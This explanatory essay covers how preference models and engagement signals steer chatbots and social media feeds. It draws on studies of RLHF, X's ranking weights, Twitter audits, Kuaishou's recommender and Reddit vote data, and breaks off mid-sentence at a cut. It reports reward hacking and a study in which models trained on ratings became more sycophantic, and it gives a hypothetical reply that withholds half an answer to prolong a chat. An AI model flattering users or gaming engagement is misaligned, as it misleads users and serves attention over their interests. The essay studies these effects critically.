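# How models of human preference become optimizers of engagement and virality

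## What preference models predict and how engagement differs

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two outputs a person would call better. Developers train it on many human choices between pairs of outputs, typically two replies that a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gave to the same message. They then use its predictions as scores to steer another model towards outputs that people are likely to choose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal.

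A company can train a model on records of clicks, replies, return visits and shares in much the same way as on considered judgements, and the model's score will then steer outputs towards attention or spread. Social media companies optimized their feeds for engagement first, and the best-known incident with a chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025. People disagree about whether such optimization serves users worse, because what people spend time on may also be evidence of what they want.

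### From choices to a score

An annotator, someone a company pays to judge outputs, reads two replies and picks the one they prefer. Developers ask for a choice rather than a score out of ten because, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes, relative judgements are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores. One annotator may give a reply seven and another may give it five for the same quality, but both can say which of two replies they prefer.

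To turn choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a hidden number r, and the chance of a choice depends only on the difference between two such numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Inverting the formula shows that if people choose A with frequency p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of choosing A.

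Nobody observes r, so a developer trains a model to estimate it. Developers usually start with an existing language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, uses one with 72 billion parameters. Training adjusts the model to make the loss, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), small across all the recorded choices. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen reply 2 points below.

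Two limits follow from the formula. First, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 8 does not mean a reply is good in any absolute sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises developers to test a reward model on pairs it has not seen and on its effect on the model it steers, rather than treat the raw score as a measure of utility. Second, the score does not show whose preference it reflects. If 70% of choices go to A, the score is the same whether everyone leans mildly towards A or three people in ten firmly want B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooling many evaluators' choices does not recover a neutral "human preference". Pooling applies a rule for weighing people against one another, which few developers choose deliberately.

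### How the score steers a model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N replies, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model, although developers can then train it on the selected replies.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model's own parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and maximize

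average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets how heavily drift counts. In the ideal solution, the probability of each reply is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Take two replies that the starting model would give equally often, with a gap of 0.85 between them, which corresponds to a 70% preference. At β = 1 the trained model gives the preferred reply 70% of the time. At β = 0.2 it gives it about 99% of the time. A moderate majority taste has become nearly uniform behaviour, and the same would happen to a moderate tendency to click.

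### The range of signals

Annotators who follow written guidelines give some of the most considered preference judgments. They read both replies side by side, usually with no stake in the answer, and the data doesn't record who needed the help or whether the advice worked. Drawing on their work at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that these annotators express priorities defined by researchers, which often differ from what everyday users want. This is the main argument for using feedback from users instead, and it has some merit.

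A user gives a thumbs-up after reading one reply, without seeing an alternative. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of feedback on recommendation platforms, notes that explicit feedback takes effort, so only a small share of users give it, and more expressive users are overrepresented. Timing also distorts the feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's character chatbots, found that users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that came later. A model trained on this feedback will undervalue clarifying questions, even though the later answers depend on them.

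Users of Meta's assistant give a heart reaction by long-pressing a message. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages receive one, often as a warm close to a conversation. Users give the reaction deliberately, so it belongs with approval signals, although the paper calls it implicit. It misses almost every exchange in which the user got what they wanted but felt no particular affection.

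A signal based on whether the user sends another message records no judgement of the response. Much of its appeal is that every chatbot user produces it, including those who never rate a response. Nie and colleagues count a conversation as continuing if the user writes again within ten minutes. By this measure, messages expressing delight, curiosity or a complaint about a wrong answer all count the same, and a user who got a complete answer and left counts as a failure. Behaviour can also be deliberate. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* describes users who manage their clicks and pauses to shape what a platform will show them.

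A return visit a day or a week later may reflect lasting value better than a quick tap does, but it also reflects habit and the lack of an alternative, and it doesn't show which reply brought the person back. Han and colleagues found such long-term signals much harder to model for that reason.

Share counts are an imperfect measure of preference. Users may share an item because they admire it or to mock it, and the total depends heavily on how many people saw it. Public votes have a similar weakness. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which draws on answers from the question sites Zhihu and Quora and the forum Reddit, treats votes as engagement rather than a direct measure of preference, because exposure, site traffic and timing all affect them. To address this, it compares only answers to the same question.

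### Approval, attention and spread

Approval is one person's verdict on an output, and attention is what that person does with it. Spread is a property of an item in an audience, and it doesn't always follow either. Suppose 90% of readers like a post but only 1% pass it on, each to 30 new people. A hundred readers bring in 30 more, then 9, and the post stops spreading. Another post appeals to few readers, but 5% pass it on, each to 30 new people. A hundred readers bring in 150, then 225. Verdicts collected from individual readers would not predict this difference.

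*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares approval with attention. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four language models side by side, without knowing which was which. Participants rated and ranked the models and named a price they would hypothetically pay for each, while the researchers logged which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to it. The favourite by rating was also the favourite by price 72% of the time. Explicit judgements matched behaviour only about 30–39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models.

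On average, the model with the highest ratings also drew the most writing from participants, so the result does not show a general conflict between what people like and what keeps them engaged. Some of the disagreement between the two measures must be noise, and participants had to talk to all four models for at least two minutes, which made their behaviour less free than at home. But the result does undermine using one measure as a stand-in for the other for a particular person.

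### Three ways the target moves

A developer can make a preference model predict engagement by changing the training labels. Nie and colleagues had annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were, then trained a model on the rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Its score therefore predicted which reply annotators would find more engaging, rather than which they would prefer overall. Developers can also skip the annotators and train a classifier on logs, using the label 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not.

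Engagement can shape a chatbot without entering its training, because a company can leave the preference labels unchanged and use usage figures to decide which version to launch. The company gets these figures from an A/B test, in which it assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the product. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week, then compared how regularly people engaged and how active the engaged users were. A company that trains eight chatbots on approval alone and releases the one people use most is doing best-of-N sampling with whole models instead of replies.

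Someone can also use the model to choose content for an audience. A marketing team might use a preference model to pick the best of fifty drafts, publish it, see which posts are shared most, and ask for more like those. The developer has changed neither the labels nor the release rule. But the annotators judged replies to a single person's request, and the process now selects for what strangers share with one another. I suspect this route is the hardest to notice from inside an AI company, because the selection happens outside it.

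### Two replies, two scores

Preference and engagement can rank the same two replies in opposite orders. Suppose, hypothetically, that a user asks how to remove a stripped screw. Reply A gives the whole method, while reply B gives half of it and offers to reveal a trick that most people miss. Annotators prefer A 70% of the time, a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in A's favour. Users continue the conversation 40% of the time after A and 60% after B, a gap in log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.81 in B's favour.

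Now let the developer add the two scores, with weight w on approval and 1 − w on continuation. A's lead over B is

0.85w − 0.81(1 − w)

which reaches zero at w ≈ 0.49. Below that weight, B wins. If both replies are among the candidates in best-of-N sampling, lowering w from 0.50 to 0.48 switches the output from A every time to B every time. RLHF responds more gradually: with β = 0.2 and equal starting probabilities, a weight of 0.4 makes the model give B about two-thirds of the time. Seven annotators in ten would still choose A.

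The threshold is near one half only because the two gaps are nearly equal. If users had continued 45% of the time with A and 55% with B, B would have needed a weight on approval below about 0.32 to score higher. Data can't determine the right weight, because preference and continuation have no natural common scale. In this example, a developer who picks the weight that yields the most further messages will pick one below 0.49.

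### Approval is a proxy too

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. In AI training, this problem is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the reward score in ways that do not serve the goal the score stood for. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the extreme case, over-optimization, as the point past which a higher proxy score means a lower true score.

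*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect by using a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of the human judge, training a separate proxy model on its labels, and optimizing against the proxy. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, under both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. These results concern errors in learning the judge's preferences, however, and more comparisons would not help if the judge preferred the wrong thing.

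Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, is the standard example. Kirk and colleagues trained two of their four models directly on people's earlier ratings, then had another AI model grade all the replies for excessive agreement and flattery. These two scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100, after allowing for length and other traits. Specific, tailored content went with an increase roughly twice as large, so participants were not rewarding flattery alone. Still, the models became more flattering even though their training data contained only ratings, with no clicks or return visits. Participants gave their ratings within a session that averaged 52 minutes, which was too short to show whether the flattery harmed anyone.

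## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A social media platform has far more posts than any user will read, so it needs a rule for ordering them. The oldest rule is reverse-chronological order, which puts the newest posts from accounts the user follows first. Most large platforms now use a ranker, which estimates how a particular user will respond to each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. This is close to best-of-N sampling, except that other users wrote the candidates.

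### Predict, weight, sum and sort

X, which was Twitter until July 2023, has published much of its ranking code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system collects a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A neural network then estimates about sixty quantities for each post. Most are probabilities: that this user will like the post, reply, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. Others are amounts, such as the seconds the user will spend looking at it, or dwell time. In its documentation, X gives the next step in one line:

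score = Σ weight × P(action)

The sum runs over all the predicted actions, and the system sorts the posts by the result. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the release of X's working weights to 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of that release, gives these among others:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
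| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post, where author and reader follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Report | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular reader will take the action. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would never affect the order. Some readers of the code divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which is wrong because the formula doesn't count likes or reports.

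Suppose the system is comparing two posts for one user, using probabilities invented for this example. The first is an acquaintance's holiday photo. The user has a 20% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.001% chance of reporting it, and will look at it for 5 seconds. Its score is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.002 + 0.02, or about 0.19. The second is a stranger's insulting post about politics. The user has a 4% chance of liking it, a 5% chance of replying, a 0.3% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, and will look at it for 15 seconds. Its score is 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.06 − 0.023 + 0.06, or about 0.37. The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the insulting post scores nearly twice as high, mostly because the user is more likely to reply to it.

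X adjusts the sum before it builds the feed. It multiplies a stranger's post by 0.75, which lowers the insult's score to about 0.28. If the user and the acquaintance follow each other, the higher reply weight raises the photo's score to 0.34, so it ranks above the insult. X also reduces the score of an author's second post to 62.5% of its original value and the third to 43.75%, and it tests some posts from small accounts by placing them near the fifteenth position.

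The probabilities are estimated from logs of past behaviour, and a better model will estimate them more accurately. But somebody at the company has to choose the weights, for example by deciding that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The balance between approval and continuation in a chatbot's reward is a similar choice.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook had already learned how much the weights matter. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, over posts and videos consumed passively. He presented the change as being for users' well-being and expected people to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, the new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare,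 and thirty for a substantial comment.

Facebook's formula gave a long comment thread the same score whether it was a friendly conversation or an argument. The company's researchers later found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. Staff also found that misinformation and toxic material were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 the company stopped boosting civic and health posts that it predicted would set off chains of reshares. It also cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero. According to documents the Washington Post reported on, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

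### The audit of Twitter

Smitha Milli and colleagues measured the effects of Twitter's ranking formula without the company's help, in an experiment from 11 to 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 active Twitter users in the United States through an online platform for paid research tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers then showed participants both sets of tweets in random order and asked them about each tweet. People could take part once in each of four waves, and the experiment recorded 1,730 participations in total.

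For every tweet, participants rated how happy, angry, sad or anxious its author seemed, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they judged a tweet political, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether its author showed hostility towards the other political side. They then said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about their own side and about the other one.

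The largest difference was in anger. Ranked tweets expressed more of it than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall (a standard deviation is the usual spread of the ratings) and by 0.75 among political tweets. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers also felt angrier after reading ranked tweets, by 0.27 standard deviations, and ranked political tweets left them feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. They felt slightly happier too, by 0.12, so the ranker was choosing emotional tweets in general as well as angry ones.

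Overall, readers wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, a small difference for a system that is supposed to be personalized. The ranker did worst on political tweets, where it also raised anger most. Readers wanted the political tweets it chose less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Tweets from the reader's political opponents made up 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological feed, contrary to the common suspicion that ranking keeps people from seeing opposing views. The ranked feed also showed readers more hostility.

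The readers rated the tweets, and they may see anger more easily in tweets they dislike. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and the results were similar. The sample leaned young and Democratic. The study also compared only two feeds at one moment, so it could not measure how years of ranking had already changed what people write, including the tweets in the chronological feed.

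### Ranking by what people say they want

The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by the answers to the last question. The researchers tested this retrospectively on the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, and it contained less hostility between political sides.

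Most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility fell for a similar reason. Attacks on the reader's own side became less common because readers had rejected them, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform that ranked this way would make its users calmer partly by showing them fewer posts from people who disagree with them.

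The researchers found a partial solution. Many tweets tied on the three-point scale, and breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweet removed much of the divisive content without lowering the feed's score with readers. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement ranker had picked half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that readers would accept.

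Other studies have also found that engagement differs from stated preference. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the engagement-based order of X users' feeds and an order based on values the users chose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also judged the balance of the whole feed, which scoring each post separately cannot capture.

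### How X ranks posts in 2026

The audit describes a system that X has since replaced. *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes weights from the 2023 code, which dates from around the time of the experiment. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. A reply therefore carried 54 times the weight of a like. By August 2026 that had fallen to 10 times, or 40 times between people who follow each other.

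Newer evidence suggests that replies remained a problem until at least the summer of 2026. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the values expressed in each person's "For You" feed with those in the "Following" feed, which holds only posts from accounts the person has chosen. The ranker was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

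The researchers explained in Fast Company Middle East that the accounts people follow mostly match their values, and that people engage with plenty of posts they agree with. But people also often reply to posts that clash with their values, and the ranker gave replies much more weight than likes. Replies, many of them arguments, make up less than 7% of interactions on X but had a large effect on the feed.

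Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted the diagnosis but said it was out of date. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", and that in July 2026 X had boosted it fifteenfold for friends' posts. The published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which is a fourfold boost. Bier said ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The Engadget writer did not see that drop in their own feed, but that is only one feed. Bier's figure comes from X, and nobody outside the company has the data to check it.

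X keeps adjusting the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick, reports that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for a tap on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and its code describes excluding predicted replies from a labelled post's score. Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this was on. If it is, X no longer counts every predicted reply in a post's favour and needs a separate model to identify which replies a post has earned honestly.

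### Experiments on live feeds

Several experiments have altered people's feeds for weeks or months and then surveyed them to look for changes in attitude rather than momentary anger. In the early ones, academics working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

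*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, and switching them to the chronological feed had almost no effect on their opinions. Among the quarter who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

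The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so its effect persisted. An experiment that only removes a ranker will miss this kind of change. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect hostility between parties or people's reported well-being. The audit found that ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their opponents immediately after reading, but this feeling may fade. The experiment tested X's algorithm as a whole, so it cannot show that predicted engagement caused the conservative tilt.

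Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternatives to engagement ranking instead of simply switching it off. Their browser extension rearranged the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people on desktop computers, from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own order. The other participants each got one of five rankers:

- One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
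- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties to find valuable.
- The last added news from 95 outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Together, the five narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades, so this small effect reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues produced a 2.1-point improvement in ten days by moving hostile partisan posts down. Stray and colleagues reached only desktop feeds, which probably made their effect smaller because most people read social media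 on phones. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

People's time on the platforms fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, as one would expect if the companies had already tuned their feeds for time. On X, it unexpectedly rose by 0.32 minutes a day. X's existing feed was evidently not the one that would keep these users longest, so on X at least, a less hostile feed need not reduce the time people spend there.

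### The case for engagement

The usual defence of engagement ranking relies on revealed preference, an approach economists often use to infer what people want from what they choose. They trust choices more than survey answers because choosing one thing means giving up another. Someone who says they want more foreign news but scrolls past all of it may just be giving the respectable answer. Defenders argue that people use X voluntarily, so if they open it more often when the ranker is on, the ranker is giving them something they value. On this view, a researcher who overrules that choice is substituting their own taste for the user's.

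Some evidence for this comes from the same experiments that critics cite. Readers in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Stray and colleagues found that their five rankings, which people used for months, together made people's reported experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop came mainly from the rankers that added news or stereotype-defying posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, even though experts had picked those designs as good for society.

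Practical considerations support the same conclusion, since engagement data is plentiful and explicit answers are scarce. Milli and colleagues suggested using a small amount of survey data to work out what each engagement signal means, and did not propose dropping engagement. Rankers already include some explicit judgements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight that the 2023 formula gave to predicted negative feedback, because it lets users teach the system what they don't want.

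### When one person wants two things

Revealed preference assumes that the person who chooses is the person who benefits. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan drop this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which chooses whatever is tempting right now, and a reflective self, which weighs whether the next post is worth the time. The reflective self gets to decide only when the impulsive self isn't tempted by the next post. The platform in the model tries to make the user better off but can observe only behaviour.

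A simplified version fits into a few lines. Suppose each post takes one minute, and a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 to the reflective self. A post is worth 2 as long as the user is still interested, and 0 afterwards. After each post, interest survives with probability q, so the user gets 1 / (1 − q) worthwhile posts on average. Once interest has gone, the reflective self would stop. But each further post is tempting enough to hold the user with probability p, which adds p / (1 − p) wasted posts on average. Each worthwhile post gains the user 1 over doing something else, and each wasted one loses 1:

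net value = 1 / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

When q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user reads five worthwhile posts and wastes a minute on one more, for a session of six posts and a net value of 4. The platform then tests two changes. The first makes posts harder to resist, raising p to 0.8. The user still reads five worthwhile posts but now wastes four minutes, so the session grows to nine posts and the net value falls to 1. In the second, the platform finds posts that hold the user's interest longer, raising q to 0.875. The user reads eight worthwhile posts and wastes one minute, so the session also grows to nine posts, but the net value rises to 7.

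An A/B test that measures session length would show the same 50% gain for both changes. Even a platform that sincerely wanted to pick the better one couldn't tell which it was, because the changes differ in what users would say about them on reflection, and the platform hasn't asked users that.

The model also explains why people sometimes delete an app they use for hours. If the platform pushes p up to 0.9, the user wastes nine posts for every five good ones, for a net value of −4. The reflective self foresees this and does better never to open the app. Engagement therefore rises with each increase in temptation until the user quits, when it drops to zero, so a company that waits for users to leave will discover the problem late.

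The defence still holds where temptation plays little part. If someone looks for a video on bleeding a radiator, watches it through and leaves, their behaviour is decent evidence of what they wanted. The defence also holds better for choices people make in advance. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, for example, the accounts people chose to follow mostly matched their values. It also has some force against any one alternative, since ranking by stated preferences produced a more one-sided feed and ranking by expert choices produced a slightly less pleasant one. Under the model, however, the fact that people use a feed more does not show that they are better off, so that claim needs evidence from outside the usage logs.

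### Kuaishou's recommender and its reward model

Recommenders have recently moved closer to the methods used to train chatbots. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender built by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The model generates a code for the next video, much as a language model generates the next word, rather than scoring a list of candidates. Kuaishou then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to recommend high-reward videos. It ran the system on two feeds that serve 400 million people a day.

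The first version, OneRec-V1, took its rewards from a learned reward model that combined several engagement goals into one score. Kuaishou's engineers could score newly generated recommendations for only about 1% of users because the scoring took so much computing. They also saw that the reward model was open to reward hacking.

The second version takes its rewards directly from what users do, mainly how long they watch. Raw watch time favours long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If a user watches forty seconds of a one-minute video, and that is longer than 90% of those past viewings, the viewing scores 0.9. Viewings with scores in the top quarter of each training batch get a reward of +1, those with a "dislike" get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

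Kuaishou ran A/B tests of the two kinds of reward and a mixture of them. The table below shows the changes on its main app relative to OneRec-V1. All three columns include the benefit of a new model design, so the differences between columns matter more than the size of each change.

| Measure | Learned reward model | Watch-time feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
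| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Each reward mostly increased what it measured. The learned model raised likes and comments, which were among its goals, while watch-time feedback led to slightly more time in the app. In a separate test, applying watch-time rewards only to videos from the company's older recommender raised watch time by 1.1% but cut comments by 5% and forwards by 2.2%. When videos that OneRec itself had recommended were added, comments and forwards both rose instead.

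Kuaishou's engineers say that user feedback directly reflects "real user preferences" and so reduces the risk of reward hacking. This revealed-preference defence is partly right. When the reward comes from actual viewing, the recommender can no longer exploit a reward model's wrong guesses about what people will watch. But the gap between what people watch and what they would endorse on reflection remains as wide as before. In the two-selves model, a recommender can raise watch time by making videos more absorbing or merely harder to put down, and the reward is the same either way. Kuaishou treats time in the app as its most important measure, and likes, comments and similar actions as indications of user experience. It did not ask users in its tests whether the time was well spent.

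Other measures on the platform worsened too. When OneRec-V2 handled every request for a test group, views of newly posted videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on its lighter version. "Cluster density", apparently a measure of how alike the recommended videos are, rose by 12% and 8% respectively. In the main trial, where the system handled only part of the traffic, people spent 0.47% and 0.74% more time in the app but were hardly any more likely to come back, with the company's seven-day measure of retention rising by only 0.07% and 0.03%.

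## Public votes used as preference data

AI developers were training models on audience response before chatbots had large audiences. They used votes from sites such as Reddit, a forum divided into thousands of communities called subreddits, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Readers of both can vote a contribution up or down, and the totals are public. A developer can therefore collect millions of comparisons between answers to the same question without paying annotators.

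### Anthropic's experiments of 2021

Anthropic, which now makes the chatbot Claude, was early to try using public votes as preference data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted preference models that could learn from a few hundred annotated pairs, because good annotation is expensive. They added a training stage after the model had learned to predict text and before it saw the small annotated dataset. In this stage, the model learned from public data which of two texts people had favoured.

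For Stack Exchange, the researchers scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted it. Twelve upvotes and fourteen both give a score of 4. The researchers paired only answers with different scores, which gave 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit gave 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that were identical up to the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The researchers used only subreddits they thought were of high quality, including AskHistorians and Showerthoughts, a forum for idle observations. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where a page with vandalism removed counted as better than the vandalized version.

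The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn from as few as 500 annotated pairs. But the votes were only a rough guide to the preferences in later tasks. When the researchers trained a model only to pick the winning text, it usually did worse on those tasks than a model that had skipped the stage. They suspected that it was learning trivial features such as length. The stage helped only when the model also learned to imitate the winning texts. Models also did better if they had learned to label each text good or bad instead of learning the full ranking. With 500 pairs, the difference was about 5 percentage points. The researchers attributed this to a model having to unlearn part of one site's ranking when the next task uses a different ranking.

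### How a comment gets its score

Each vote is an explicit judgement, but a comment's score also depends on how many people saw it:

score ≈ readers who see it × (share voting up − share voting down)

Suppose someone asks a baking forum why their bread collapsed. The first answer appears within minutes, and 5,000 people see it. Its upvotes exceed its downvotes by 4% of viewers, for a score of 200. A better answer arrives four hours later. Its margin is 10%, but only 1,000 people see it, so it scores 100. A dataset built on raw scores would record the worse answer as preferred. Askell and colleagues describe no correction for posting time.

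An early lead also tends to grow. Reddit usually shows high-scoring comments first, much as a social media feed ranks posts, so later readers mostly see the comments that are already ahead. The score itself also sways people. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave one fake upvote each to randomly chosen comments on a news-discussion site. Those comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers cancelled them out.

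Communities also reward different tones. A long answer full of citations may do well among historians and poorly in a gaming forum, so a model trained on both has to infer which kind of forum it is in. Scores vary so much in size between subreddits that *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), which rewarded a model for writing comments likely to be upvoted, recorded only whether a score was positive or negative.

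A joke about collapsed bread has more potential voters than advice about proving times, because anyone can judge the joke in two seconds but only an experienced baker can tell whether the advice is right. This is true even if everyone who understands the advice finds it more useful than the joke.

### The Stanford dataset's timing rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2022, deals with the first of these problems. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which still uses the dataset for training, explains that a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted after the other comment and scored higher anyway. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that ELI5,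 an earlier dataset of Reddit answers, did not use posting times this way.

Under this rule, the two bread answers don't form a pair because the later one got fewer votes. If the later answer had reached 210 votes, it would rightly have counted as preferred, since it had less time to collect them.

A later comment doesn't always get fewer readers, though. If it picks up a few quick votes, it can move to the top of the page and push the earlier one out of sight. After that, its lead may come from its position and from readers being swayed by earlier votes. The rule also excludes every pair in which the earlier answer was better, such as one from an expert who replied at once. It doesn't filter out votes won by tone or humor either, since a late joke can outscore an early answer.

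*Data Checklist* (2024), a study of hidden patterns in datasets, found that the relative length of two comments also helps predict which one won. The text still predicts the winner when the lengths are equal, so a model trained on these pairs learns more than a preference for long comments.

### Training a model against Reddit's votes

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used votes as the reward itself. They hoped that Reddit's scores, known as karma, would teach models to "read the room", for example to sense when a joke is welcome. They collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. They then trained a small language model to predict the label from the conversation alone, without the subreddit, the time or the author's name. It was right on 71% of the comments it had not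 seen.

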